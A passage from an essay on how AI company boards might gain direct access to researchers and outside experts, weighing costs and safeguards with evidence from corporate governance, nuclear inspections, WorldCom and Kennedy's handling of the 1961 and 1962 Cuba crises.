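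Staff can mistake a director's question for an order without the director noticing. Suppose a director asks a researcher whether the team has tested a model for sabotage. The researcher takes this as a request and spends the next two weeks on sabotage tests. The planned work is delayed, although neither the manager nor the board decided that it should be. A director can prevent most of this by saying that they are only asking for information, and by sending any request for work through the chief executive. Staff will still notice what interests directors, so any contact will have a little of this effect.

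Managers may also lose authority over people who can appeal above them. A team lead has to stop some projects so that others can finish. If a researcher can get a director to reverse such a decision, the lead will be tempted to avoid unpopular ones. A director who only listens, and then asks the chief executive to explain, leaves the lead's decision standing. But staff stop speaking up when they think it pointless, as Reitzig and Maciejovsky's experiment suggested, so a director who never changes anything will soon hear very little. Careful rules cannot fully remove this harm, because part of the benefit of access comes from cases where someone overrules a manager.

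The damage that comes from secrecy is easier to avoid. Henri Fayol, the French mining executive whose 1916 book made the chain of command a principle of management, allowed a shortcut that he called a gangplank. Employees in different departments could deal with each other directly if their superiors had agreed and were told afterwards what they had done. Fayol was writing about contact between departments, but the same condition works for contact with a director. A manager who knows that the board talks to ten researchers every quarter has much less reason to worry than one who hears that a director had a private lunch with a researcher.

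Staff can also use access to overseers to fight for budgets and promotion. The economist Paul Milgrom argued in 1988 that employees will spend time lobbying anyone whose decisions affect them, and that the firm loses this time even if the lobbying changes no decisions. He thought firms might therefore benefit from limiting access to decision-makers. Connelly similarly compares the branches and specialties of the armed forces to tribes and parties with interests of their own.

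In AI safety it is often impossible to tell lobbying from warning. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its team on controlling superhuman AI a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. A team member who complained to a director would have been both asking for a bigger budget and reporting that the company was breaking a public safety commitment. To sort this out, the director would have had to hear the complaint, check the allocation records and talk to whoever had refused the requests. The harm from lobbying therefore depends mostly on hearing only one side, which can happen just as easily when the director hears only from the chief executive.

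The most serious danger of overseers bypassing executives is that executives will tell the board less. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argue that chief executives who share information get better advice from directors, but also give them more to use against the chief executive. A chief executive may therefore prefer to keep quiet if the directors are tough monitors, and shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendlier board. A director who collects criticism from staff looks like a tough monitor. Consulting outside experts can provoke the same reaction, because executives may write blander papers if they expect a critic to read them.

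Connelly recounts that in the months before the Iraq war, Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, would not let other cabinet members keep copies of the war-planning briefings because he had seen too many such documents reach the press within hours. Connelly blames both Rumsfeld and the leakers. But Rumsfeld would have had less reason to hold back if his colleagues had asked him hard questions and kept the answers to themselves.

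Executives would have to hold back a great deal before a board ended up knowing less overall. In the earlier example, conversations that revealed 30 per cent of the bad news raised the board's total from 41 to 59 per cent. If executives retaliated, the share reaching the board through the chain would have to fall below about 16 per cent before the board knew less than it did at the start. But the numbers are invented, and bad news about models is only part of what a board needs. If an executive stops being frank about launch plans or a deal with a large customer, researchers cannot supply what the board loses. A board with the right to demand documents is better protected, but it has to know which ones to ask for.

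### Why a manager might hire weaker staff

Direct access could do harm even before anyone uses it. In *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (2004), the economists Guido Friebel and Michael Raith argued that managers who expect their subordinates to talk to the boss may deliberately hire less capable ones.

Suppose a manager values their post at 10, and hiring an able subordinate would add 2 by improving the team's results. Skip-level contact adds a 30 per cent chance that this subordinate will outperform the manager and take the post. The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is more than the gain of 2, so the manager hires someone weaker. The firm loses an able employee and learns nothing from skip-level contact, because the weaker recruit has no better claim to the job than the manager.

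The full model, which Friebel and Raith set out in a 2001 working version, has three people: the head of a firm, a manager and a worker.

1. The head hires a manager, who may be good or bad at the job and finds out which only after starting.
2. The manager recruits and trains a worker. It takes effort to find an able one, and it can also take effort to get a plainly weak one past the head.
3. The two carry out a project, and the head sees only whether it succeeds.
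4. If the manager is bad and the worker is good, the worker can prove it, for instance with memos showing that the manager rejected a better plan. The proof reaches the head with probability φ, which is 0 under a strict chain of command and 1 when access is completely open.
5. A head who receives the proof dismisses the manager and promotes the worker. Otherwise the head keeps the manager after a success and hires a new one after a failure.

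Suppose a bad manager's project has a 40 per cent chance of success with an able worker and a 20 per cent chance with a weak one. Under a strict chain of command, the able worker doubles the manager's chance of keeping the job. If the worker has direct access to overseers, the manager keeps the job only if the project succeeds and the worker's proof fails to get through. If φ is the chance that the proof gets through, the manager's chance with an able worker is (1 − φ) × 40 per cent. At φ = 0.3 that is 28 per cent, still better than the 20 per cent with a weak worker, but at φ = 0.6 it is only 16 per cent. The manager is safer with a weak worker once φ exceeds 0.5.

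If access is completely open and the head has no control over hiring, every bad manager hires a weak worker, and no worker has anything to report. A strict chain of command produces no reports either, but it gives bad managers a reason to hire good workers. Friebel and Raith prove that in this case a strict chain of command is better than complete openness, as long as openness brings no other benefit and the future counts for no more than the present. Without those conditions, either complete or partial openness can be best.

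Several of the assumptions fit a director badly. In the model, the worker wants the manager's job and the head can grant it, but a director does not promote researchers. If that cut the chance of replacement in the first example from 30 to 5 per cent, the expected loss would be 0.5 and the manager would hire the able candidate. Openness also has a large separate benefit at an AI developer, because staff can tell directors about dangerous models as well as bad managers. In the theory, a larger benefit of this kind justifies more openness. Friebel and Raith also expect more openness where pay follows the outside market, since a manager who loses a post then loses less. This fits AI researchers fairly well, because rival companies compete to hire them.

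The protection is incomplete because, as Friebel and Raith point out, a bad report can get a superior dismissed even in firms that never promote people into their immediate superior's job. A director who tells the chief executive that a team lead suppresses findings could likewise get that lead dismissed without promoting anyone. The theory also applies more strongly near the top, where the head of research may be a rival to the chief executive in a way that a junior researcher is not. A chief executive who knows that directors talk regularly with the head of research has some reason to prefer someone mediocre in that job.

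The evidence for the theory is indirect. Friebel and Raith cite warnings in management handbooks about resentment among bypassed managers, and a survey of 305 firms in which only 9 per cent reported using subordinates' appraisals of their bosses. Firms might avoid such appraisals for many other reasons, such as the paperwork. In one of the handbooks, John Baird concedes that skipping levels often makes communication more accurate, and advises reassuring the people who have been bypassed.

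Judging by the model, severance pay for managers who lose their posts this way would be a more solid reassurance. In the first example, severance worth 4 would reduce the expected loss to 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, just below the gain from hiring well. A board could also stay out of decisions about managers below the chief executive and say so publicly, though this would work only if the managers believed it.

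## The case for direct access under fixed rules

Supporters of fixed rules accept that people play down bad news as they pass it up a hierarchy, and that secret conversations weaken managers. They want overseers to speak with staff and outside experts on a schedule known to the whole company, under rules that the board or the regulator sets before any dispute begins.

The schedule matters because people draw conclusions from unscheduled meetings. If a director talks to researchers only when something seems wrong, the chief executive can take each meeting as an accusation, and colleagues can guess that whoever went in had complained. Nobody can infer either from a meeting if the director sees six researchers every quarter whatever is happening. The New York Stock Exchange requires directors who are not managers to hold regularly scheduled sessions without management (*NYSE Corporate Governance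 Requirements Finalized*, Corporate Counsel Business Journal). NYSE (2003) explained that a regular schedule keeps people from drawing a negative inference when directors call such a session.

### Multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, argued that presidents wasted the disagreements among their own officials. Some presidents centralised decisions and heard little dissent. Others let departments bargain, and the most influential department tended to win. Under George's "multiple advocacy", the leader would make sure that somebody spoke for each serious option, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before they affected the decision. Advocates could come from different parts of the organisation or, if necessary, from outside it.

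George thought this would work only if the advocates were fairly evenly matched, the president took part, and there was time for a real debate. He also listed signs of trouble: advisers settle their differences privately and present a unanimous recommendation, nobody argues for an unpopular option, or the leader depends on a single channel of information. A board that hears about safety only from the chief executive has the last of these problems and may well have the other two.

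To follow George's advice about resources, a board would have to do more than listen. An executive who wants to launch a model may have revenue forecasts and a staff to prepare the slides, while the researcher who doubts a test has a two-page note and other work to do. The board would have the chief executive free the researcher for a week to prepare the case properly, and might pay an outside specialist to help.

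Destler (1972) replied in the same journal issue with *Comment*, subtitled "Some 'Limits and Costs'". At an AI developer, the most obvious drawback is delay, since a rival may launch while the board is still debating. A leader can also stage a debate after making up their mind, which wastes everyone's effort and teaches staff that speaking up is pointless.

Thirty years later, George reviewed the evidence with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They concluded that such practices had helped uncover avoidable errors, but that leaders had applied them so unevenly that they were hard to evaluate. Because George was judging his own idea, their admission of that difficulty deserves more weight than their praise.

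Multiple advocacy also depends on the advocates wanting to be heard. A president's advisers usually do, but a researcher who fears for their job may prefer to be left alone. Inspectors and auditors have more experience with people who are reluctant to talk.

### How inspectors and auditors do it

Inspectors from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) may enter a workplace and "question privately" any employer, owner, operator, agent or employee there, under the federal statute published on govinfo. They interview non-managers in private whatever the employer prefers, according to J. J. Keller's *Is a company required to let OSHA privately interview an employee* (2025). Under OSHA's rule *Consultation with employees*, any employee must also get a chance to tell the inspector about a violation.

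A power to interview does little good if officials don't use it. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how OSHA checked employers' records of injuries. GAO found that inspectors did not routinely interview workers and so missed information from the only source of data besides employers. The audits took place about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left. GAO recommended that OSHA require interviews and find substitutes for workers who were unavailable, but it now lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented. AI researchers also change jobs often, so an overseer who waits for an annual review may find that the person who ran a test has left.

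The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, uses interviews more. Under the eCFR's *Consultation with workers during inspections*, its inspectors "may consult privately with workers" as much as they think an effective inspection requires. Workers may also speak or write to inspectors privately. Company representatives can accompany inspectors during other parts of the visit, but not during these talks. In July 2026, the NRC proposed an overhaul of its radiation rules that would leave this one unchanged.

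The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an American advocacy group, blames severe safety problems at the Millstone and Davis-Besse nuclear plants on workplaces where managers ignored workers or retaliated against them.

The best evidence that interviews work comes from Watts Bar, a nuclear plant in Tennessee. In late 2015 the NRC began to review whether the plant's workers felt able to raise safety issues, after inspections and workers' allegations gave it cause for concern. It interviewed staff over several months and concluded in March 2016 that operators did not feel they could use every available channel to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, although it had found no serious safety violations. After mediation in 2017, the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, agreed to an extensive list of corrections, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting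 Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*.

The interviews helped establish that staff were afraid before their silence had led to a known serious violation. But some workers had already come forward, and nobody can tell whether an accident would have followed. The commission's finding was also too narrow. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture* reports that an inspector general's investigators later heard of harassment and retaliation in other departments. They also found that the company's employee-concerns staff had written the executive summary of a supposedly independent report. A board that asks for an independent review should therefore read all of it, or at least find out who wrote the summary.

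Directors of listed companies already know a form of private access. New York Stock Exchange rules require a board's audit committee to "meet separately, periodically" with management and with the internal auditors. Internal auditors are employees who check the company's controls, so they are in much the same position as safety researchers. A chief executive has little reason to take offence at these meetings, because every company listed on the exchange must hold them.

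The UK Corporate Governance Code extends the idea to the whole workforce. As Euronext (2024) reproduces it, boards should use at least one of three methods: give an employee a seat on the board, set up a formal staff advisory panel, or assign a non-executive director, who has no management job, to hear from staff. A board that uses none of these must explain what it does instead. The current version applies to financial years from January 2025, according to the FRC (2024), the regulator that issues the code.

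A workforce director gets a vote, but one employee can hardly know what every team thinks. A panel includes more people, but its members soon become known as representatives, and a junior researcher with an awkward doubt may not want that role. A designated director can talk to anyone, but what they learn depends heavily on their curiosity. Derwent London's *Board committees* describes a mixed arrangement at the property company, with two independent directors, an executive director and four employees nominated by the workforce. The executive can answer complaints on the spot, which is fair but probably makes employees less likely to raise some of them. None of these methods was designed for technical dangers, and a company could follow the code for years without discussing a safety test.

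### Who picks the staff

When executives choose who briefs overseers, they can pick people who understand the model, because they know who ran which test. But even honest executives will make a skewed choice. They will tend to pick senior staff who explain things well and have time, and these traits have little to do with whether someone is worried about the model.

If an overseer draws researchers' names by lot, the meetings can include people who are too timid to volunteer, and attending does not reveal that someone has a concern to raise. Waiting for volunteers would bring in people with something to say, but it would lose both of these advantages.

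If 8 of a company's 40 safety researchers hold the same serious concern, a director who draws 6 names by lot has about a 76 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the 8. The chance of missing them all is 32/40 × 31/39 × … × 27/35, or about 0.24. A list of 6 chosen by executives may include none of them, since 32 other researchers are available.

An overseer can meet someone who has the concern without hearing about it, so the last column of the table assumes that each of the 8 has a 50% chance of speaking up when asked.

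| Researchers drawn | Chance of meeting at least one of the 8 | Chance of hearing the concern |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61% | 35% |
| 6 | 76% | 48% |
| 8 | 86% | 59% |
| 10 | 92% | 67% |

Nuclear inspectors draw samples of about this size. In April 2025 guidance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells them to interview about 20 per cent of the group closest to the problem and 10 per cent of other major groups, chosen at random from staff rosters. If a group has 40 researchers, that means 8 people from the closest group or 4 from another. They check that the people who arrive are the ones they chose, question any substitutes, and ask supervisors to leave and speak with inspectors separately.

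A second, separate draw of 6 raises the overall chance of meeting at least one of the 8 to 94 per cent, provided that all 8 still work there and still hold the concern. But random draws are a poor way to find a concern that few people hold. If only one of the 40 researchers has noticed something, a draw of 6 has a 15 per cent chance of including that person.

A board should therefore also take volunteers, and it can hide them among the staff chosen by lot. If a director meets ten people in a day and only the director knows which six were chosen by lot, colleagues cannot tell who asked for a meeting. There is no roster of outside experts to draw from, so the board should choose them itself and follow George in including at least one who disagrees with the company's case.

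### Notice, names and confidentiality

Executives who know about a meeting beforehand can supply background and will not feel ambushed, but they can also coach staff or assign urgent work to someone they don't want at the meeting. The board can get most of the benefit of notice by announcing the dates and selection method but withholding the names until the day. A regulator has a stronger case for arriving unannounced, because its surprise inspections do not suggest a plan to replace the chief executive, as a board's might.

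It is harder to decide whether to record names. If a board does, a director can ask further questions later and cannot pass off one researcher's opinion as the view of "several members of staff". But a list of names can leak, and the other side in a lawsuit may demand it. Nuclear inspectors tell people in group interviews that the commission will destroy its records of who took part. A board could keep a full note of what people said and how many said it, and keep a name only if the researcher agrees to a follow-up.

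The director also has to decide how much confidentiality to promise. An absolute promise would encourage candour, but the director might have to break it. If a researcher reveals that a model due for release next week has failed a dangerous-capability test, the board must act, and the executives may work out who spoke. Inspectors following the nuclear guidance promise only that they will not attribute information to individuals "to the extent possible". They warn people in a group that the others can hear them, and that details of an event involving only one person may identify that person. Such a warning will make some researchers less open, but a broken promise would discourage them more.

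The commission has had trouble with this among its own employees. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture* describes focus groups in which agency staff discussed its open-door policy. Several had gone to a more senior manager about a problem with their supervisor, and in every case they described, the supervisor learned of the meeting and promptly confronted them. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to share them, so these accounts do not show how often this happens. But an open-door policy with no rule about what the listener may repeat can expose staff to the supervisor they were trying to avoid.

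### Instructions, replies and retaliation

Barring directors from giving staff instructions keeps it clear who is responsible for a model's safety, but it could be awkward in an emergency. A director who hears that a test is running out of control might want to tell the researcher to stop it immediately. In almost every case, calling the chief executive would be enough, and if the chief executive refused to act, the board could meet the same day. A sensible exception would let a director ask staff to preserve records, because this changes nobody's work and the records may be gone by the time the board meets.

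Under the nuclear rule, workers who report a violation to an inspector must still follow the radiation-protection instructions that their employer is required to give them. Likewise, a researcher who tells a director that a test is useless should keep running it until a manager or the board decides otherwise.

The right of reply protects executives from a researcher who is mistaken or knows only some of the facts. The nuclear guidance bars inspectors from relying on one interviewee's information until other sources have confirmed it. At Watts Bar, TVA replied a month after the commission's letter, in its *Response to NRC Letter Concerning a Chilled Work Environment* (2016). By then the commission had already published its critical conclusion but had not yet issued the corrective order.

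Asking executives for a reply also has drawbacks. The question may reveal who raised the matter, and a reply that takes a month will come too late if the launch is next week. Executives can also usually produce a more polished answer than the researcher could. A director can reduce the first problem by asking about the issue without mentioning the conversation, for instance by requesting the raw results of four tests when only one is in doubt. The board can require the reply before the release decision. It can also show the reply to an independent specialist, who may notice that it answers a slightly different question.

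People can disagree about how far to protect staff from retaliation for speaking to directors. A rule that these staff cannot be dismissed for a year would be easy to understand and hard to evade, but it would also shelter poor performers, and managers would resent it. A simple ban on retaliation is fairer to managers, but it does little about less obvious punishments, such as duller projects or less computing power.

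Choosing interviewees by lot lets the board check for retaliation. Those chosen should, on average, do as well afterwards as researchers who were not. If they get worse reviews or leave sooner, retaliation may be the reason. With 24 interviews a year, the comparison would detect only severe retaliation. Someone, perhaps an outside lawyer, would also have to keep the names that the board might otherwise destroy, so the board can't check for retaliation and also fully protect staff from exposure.

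### When the concern is about an executive

All of this assumes that executives may know about the meetings and will get to respond. If the concern is that the chief executive has misled the board, advance notice lets that executive remove evidence or pressure witnesses.

The case of the telephone company WorldCom shows why an executive's right of reply should come after the evidence is collected. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's head of internal audit, reported to the finance chief, Scott Sullivan. Her team found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments, which made its profits look larger. When Sullivan learned of the audit, he asked her to postpone it. She went to Max Bobbitt, who chaired the board's audit committee. Cooper's team had collected the evidence by the time the committee heard Sullivan's defence. The committee gave him a weekend to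 put his defence in writing, and the board dismissed him a few days later.

Boards now have more formal routes for such cases. US securities Rule 10A-3 requires audit committees to let employees report accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously, according to NYSE guidance. A similar route for AI safety would let employees report to an independent director, who could start an inquiry without telling the person under investigation. Some of the laws discussed later in connection with AI developers provide such routes.

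The exception needs limits, because a researcher could try to turn any dispute into an accusation. A board might require two independent directors to agree that there is a specific allegation of concealment or deception, and then give them perhaps 30 days before the executive must be told. A shorter period would be fairer to the executive but would leave outside investigators less time to examine the models as well as the emails. Regular interviews make the inquiry easier to start, because a few extra questions will not alert anyone.

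### Ceremony, small teams and coaching

Rules that keep contact from doing harm can also make it useless. A director who visits on a scheduled day and asks only approved questions may learn little, yet still report that staff are engaged. British companies have had some of this trouble. The Accountant reported that their regulator welcomed the greater attention to the workforce but wanted companies to show what effect the feedback had on board decisions.

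Asking everyone the same questions lets the director compare the answers and notice if they get worse. But nobody can write a question in advance about a problem nobody has thought of. The nuclear guidance therefore lets interviewers combine set questions with open ones. A board could also record each year which matters it first learned of in these interviews and what it did about them. An empty list after two years might mean that executives report very well, or that staff have stopped raising concerns. Comparing a few researchers' original notes with the board papers would help to tell which.

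Small teams are harder to protect. If only four people test for deceptive behaviour and a director asks the chief executive a pointed question about those tests, the chief executive can easily guess that it came from one of them. When a department has too few people for separate group interviews, nuclear inspectors can mix its staff with others or see them individually. Overseers could also interview all four people so that being interviewed singles nobody out, but the content of a remark may still reveal who made it. Protection for such a team therefore has to come mainly from the board's willingness to act if someone is punished, which researchers will judge by what happened to the last person who spoke.

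Staff may also arrive with prepared answers. ScottMadden (2013), a consultancy, describes helping a nuclear plant prepare for an inspection, partly through a communications strategy. The inspectors later praised the "excellent participation and energy" in their focus groups. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone told workers what to say, and explaining an inspection to nervous staff may make them more forthcoming. But ScottMadden estimated that the good result spared the plant a larger inspection that would have cost $100–200 million to prepare for. An AI developer with a launch at stake could have as strong a reason to coach its researchers.

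Coaching works best on general questions, such as whether the company takes safety seriously, and much less well when the director asks to see the notes from a particular test and asks which result surprised the researcher most. Keeping the names secret until the day also makes coaching riskier for the company. Executives who do not know which 6 of the 40 the director will draw have to coach all 40, and one of them may well mention it.

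## Did direct contact improve Kennedy's decisions?

People who want leaders to talk to specialists and outsiders often cite President John F. Kennedy. In April 1961 he approved an invasion of Cuba that failed within three days. In October 1962, with largely the same advisers, he got the Soviet Union to remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba without a war. Kennedy questioned more people the second time, and several records of what they told him survive. These records support a narrower claim than people usually draw from the story.

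### What Kennedy did not hear in 1961

On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs. Several warnings had never reached Kennedy. The psychologist Irving Janis recounted in *Groupthink* that the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, did not pass on strong objections from three officials, including his own deputy and his intelligence chief. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, had reported that an early version of the plan had a "fair chance" of success. The general who led their review later said he had meant odds of about three to one against.

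The people running the operation were even more pessimistic. Jacob Esterline, who managed it at the CIA, and Jack Hawkins, the marine colonel who planned the landing, went to see their superior, Richard Bissell, about a week before the invasion. They told him it would fail and that they wanted to resign. Bissell persuaded them to stay and did not tell Kennedy. Both men described the visit in an interview that Peter Kornbluh published in *Bay of Pigs Declassified* (1998). A short conversation with either of them would have given Kennedy a good reason to call off the invasion.

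Kennedy did have some direct contact in 1961, but it didn't help. Bissell, who ranked below the CIA's director, briefed Kennedy in person, but he was the plan's main advocate. Senator J. William Fulbright, an outsider Kennedy had invited, spoke to the advisers against the invasion. According to Janis, Kennedy then moved to the next item without asking for reactions. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, had given Kennedy his objections in a memorandum but said little in meetings. When Kennedy asked the advisers one by one for their verdict, he did not call on Schlesinger.

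Kennedy's informality may have made this worse. Smith (1988), who had been executive secretary of the National Security Council, describes how the new administration abolished two interdepartmental boards that Eisenhower had used. One prepared papers that set out where departments disagreed. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought the boards rigid and "paper-ridden". He may have been right, but officials with doubts lost a routine way to record them.

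Robert Lovett said in *Robert A. Lovett Oral History Interview* (1964) that Kennedy's close advisers had not served him well. Lovett, a former defence secretary, had spent five years on a board that reviewed the CIA, and he knew that its officers abroad tended to become too enthusiastic about local allies. He thought Kennedy learned from the failure to ask what would happen if a plan went wrong and to rely on experienced specialists in their own fields. Kennedy also replaced the CIA's leaders and brought General Maxwell Taylor into the White House as an adviser. He set up the Situation Room, where his staff could read cables from the departments without waiting for someone to summarise them.

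### The analysts on 16 October

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Two days later Kennedy gathered a group of senior officials to advise him. On 22 October he formally named them the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. It had a dozen members and often consulted other experts inside and outside government, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings, so historians can compare what participants said at the time with what they later remembered.

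The photographs meant little to anyone without training. The objects in them could easily pass for trucks or farm equipment, according to History News Network. Arthur Lundahl, who ran the CIA's photographic centre, and Sidney Graybeal, a missile analyst, came to the first meeting to explain them. Kennedy asked whether the missile was ready to fire, and Graybeal said it was not, according to the John F. Kennedy Library's transcript of the tape, *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962). When Kennedy asked how long they had, Graybeal would not guess.

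The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, then asked Graybeal about nuclear warheads. Graybeal said the analysts had looked hard and found no isolated or specially guarded area that might hold them. McNamara pointed out that the site had no fence. He concluded that the warheads were probably not there and that the missiles could not yet fire. When another adviser, probably Taylor, pressed him, Graybeal conceded that the crew could have one missile ready in two or three hours if they had checked everything.

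These answers mattered because McNamara then insisted that any air strike must come before the missiles were operational. If Graybeal had said they were ready, the advisers would have had to choose between an immediate attack and none. Instead they had some time, though nobody could say how much, and they spent most of a week arguing.

The discussion also shows how a summary can weaken specialists' answers. On the tape, Graybeal answered "No, sir" and then explained what he was unsure about. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* (1962), his answer became that it was difficult to say whether any of the missiles were operational. That summary is defensible, but a president who read only the memorandum would not have known which way the analyst leaned.

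However, the analysts did not bypass their superiors, since the CIA's deputy director, Marshall Carter, took part in the briefing. Kennedy gained the chance to ask questions that no briefing paper had anticipated, and to hear an expert decline to answer. When McNamara asked whether a fortified installation near Havana might hold warheads, Lundahl said he could not tell from photographs alone.

Direct contact did not correct an assumption that the specialists and their superiors shared. The first warheads had reached Cuba on 4 October, although Americans learned this only decades later. In *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), the journalist Michael Dobbs reported that CIA analysts had photographs of the main depot but discounted it, partly because it had only a single fence. Both the analysts and McNamara expected the Soviets to guard warheads more heavily.

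Better evidence did not always make the advisers more cautious. On 18 October Lundahl showed Kennedy what looked like sites for longer-range missiles, which could reach most of the United States. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) reports that the news had already led Taylor and the other chiefs to favour a full invasion. McNamara told Kennedy that morning that no smaller military action made sense. By the end of the meeting he was leaning towards a naval blockade, mainly because of how he thought the Soviets would respond to an attack.

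### General Sweeney's estimate

Admirers of Kennedy's method cite Walter Sweeney more than any other specialist. Sweeney headed Tactical Air Command, whose pilots would have attacked the missiles, and he met Kennedy at the White House on Sunday 21 October. Time later published a participant's recollection, apparently McNamara's, in which Kennedy asked whether Sweeney could be certain of destroying all the missiles and Sweeney replied that "one or two or five" might be left. The participant recalled knowing at that moment that Kennedy would choose a blockade.

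But records from the time show that Kennedy already had a discouraging estimate, and had largely made up his mind, a day before Sweeney arrived. On 20 October he asked Taylor the same kind of question, and Taylor replied with the date on which the chiefs wanted to attack, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1962). McNamara later answered that a strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best. Before the meeting ended, Kennedy said he was ready to go ahead with the blockade.

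Sweeney told Kennedy that the strike would succeed but would probably not destroy every known missile, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). Taylor estimated that it would destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. But the Americans had located only about 30 of the roughly 48 missiles they believed were in Cuba. If the strike destroyed 27 of the 30, about 21 would survive, though not all of those would have been ready to fire.

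CIA director John McCone, who arrived late to the meeting, recorded a more optimistic figure. In *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* (1962), he wrote that McNamara and Taylor could not give absolute assurance that a strike would destroy all the missiles, but "indicated a 90 per cent probability". A reader could easily think that the strike had a nine in ten chance of removing the whole threat. This is a good reason for an overseer to hear such an estimate in person and ask what it is a percentage of.

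Sweeney did change Kennedy's mind about which targets to hit. On 20 October Kennedy had ordered the military to plan a strike on only the missiles and missile sites, and had said the United States could live with Soviet bombers in Cuba. Sweeney strongly recommended attacking the bombers and fighters as well. Kennedy agreed that any strike should probably include them, which raised the plan to 500 sorties. Taylor told the chiefs that if they attacked, the president wanted to "do the whole job", according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*.

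The clearest effect of the meeting was therefore a larger backup plan. Sweeney also favoured attacking the next morning, but Kennedy declined. Kennedy accepted Sweeney's professional opinion on what a strike required but decided for himself whether to order one, much as Cohen would have wanted.

### Thompson on Khrushchev

Llewellyn Thompson had been ambassador in Moscow until that summer and knew the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, personally. He was a senior diplomat and a full member of ExComm, so Kennedy did not have to go around Rusk to hear from him. But he was there for his specialist knowledge, and he probably influenced the outcome more than any other specialist Kennedy consulted.

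On 18 October Bundy asked Thompson what he would do. Thompson preferred a blockade. He said a surprise attack would kill many Russians and Khrushchev would have to respond. He doubted that Soviet ships would challenge a blockade, particularly one with a legal basis, because the Soviets cared more about legality than their behaviour suggested. He also advised making it as easy as possible for Khrushchev to back down. Kennedy objected that a blockade would leave the existing missiles in place. Thompson answered that the United States should demand their removal and keep watching, and that it might still have to attack in the end.

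He made mistakes too. He thought the Soviets could easily have hidden the missiles in the woods and had left them visible because they wanted to negotiate. Naftali and Zelikow point out that hiding them was hard. He also said he did not think Khrushchev would ever "just back down".

His most valuable advice came in the meetings of 27 October, which are transcribed in *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* (Bundy and Blight, 1987). Khrushchev had first offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, then publicly demanded that it also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Kennedy thought Khrushchev could no longer settle for the first offer. Thompson told Kennedy he disagreed, arguing that what mattered to Khrushchev was being able to say he had saved Cuba from an invasion.

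Kennedy's letter that evening accepted the first offer, as Thompson advised. But Kennedy also had his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately promise the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove the Jupiters, so it is hard to be sure whether the letter or the promise persuaded Khrushchev. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali's *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), which draws on Soviet records, concludes that Khrushchev had decided to accept before he learned of the promise. If so, Thompson had judged Khrushchev correctly and Kennedy had been too pessimistic.

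An AI company's directors might get the same kind of help from someone who has spent years studying how models behave under pressure. That person can be wrong about details, as Thompson was about the woods, and still correct a director on the deciding point. Thompson could do this because he was in the room when the question came up. If he had instead sent a written assessment on 18 October, Kennedy would have read that Khrushchev was unlikely to back down.

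### Three eminent outsiders

Kennedy also consulted Lovett and two other elder statesmen: Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, and John McCloy, a lawyer who had governed the American zone of occupied Germany. They offered experience and a view from outside the administration, but they knew nothing about the missiles that Kennedy's staff had not told them. Their role was therefore quite different from the analysts', though people sometimes cite both groups as evidence for talking to experts.

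The men Kennedy consulted disagreed. Acheson met him on 18 October and wanted an immediate air strike on the missile sites, without warning. McCloy, whom Kennedy had telephoned earlier, also favoured force, including an invasion if necessary, according to Kai Bird's biography *The Chairman* (1992). Lovett recalled urging a blockade as the first step. Kennedy also had McCone sound out Eisenhower, and McCone thought the former president would recommend an all-out attack aimed first at Havana.

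We don't know for certain what Lovett advised. Around midnight Kennedy dictated a summary of the day's advice, because he hadn't been able to tape the evening meeting, and said that Lovett "was not convinced that any action was desirable". Lovett gave his own account two years later, but he had kept notes. Bundy had briefed Lovett that afternoon and argued that night for taking no action, so Kennedy may have confused the two men's views. Or Lovett may have sounded more doubtful than he remembered. A director who consults several experts in a day could easily confuse their views, and should write down each one's advice straight away.

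Kennedy could not have followed all this advice, and he could have found an eminent supporter for almost any course, so it is hard to credit the outsiders with his decision. They may have helped him see the best case for each option, as George's multiple advocacy requires. They were certainly useful after he had decided, when Acheson flew to Paris to brief President de Gaulle and McCloy worked on the removal of the missiles. The State Department's *October 29, 1962* lists a telephone call that day between McCloy and Rusk about inspections.

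### Did Kennedy escape groupthink?

Janis explained both outcomes by the way the advisers worked together. He used the word "groupthink", which the journalist William H. Whyte had coined in 1952. In Janis's account, members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop judging the alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves and take silence for consent. Some become "mindguards", who protect the leader from unwelcome information. Rusk did this in 1961 when he withheld his colleagues' objections. Robert Kennedy did it too when he took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him not to push his objections any further.

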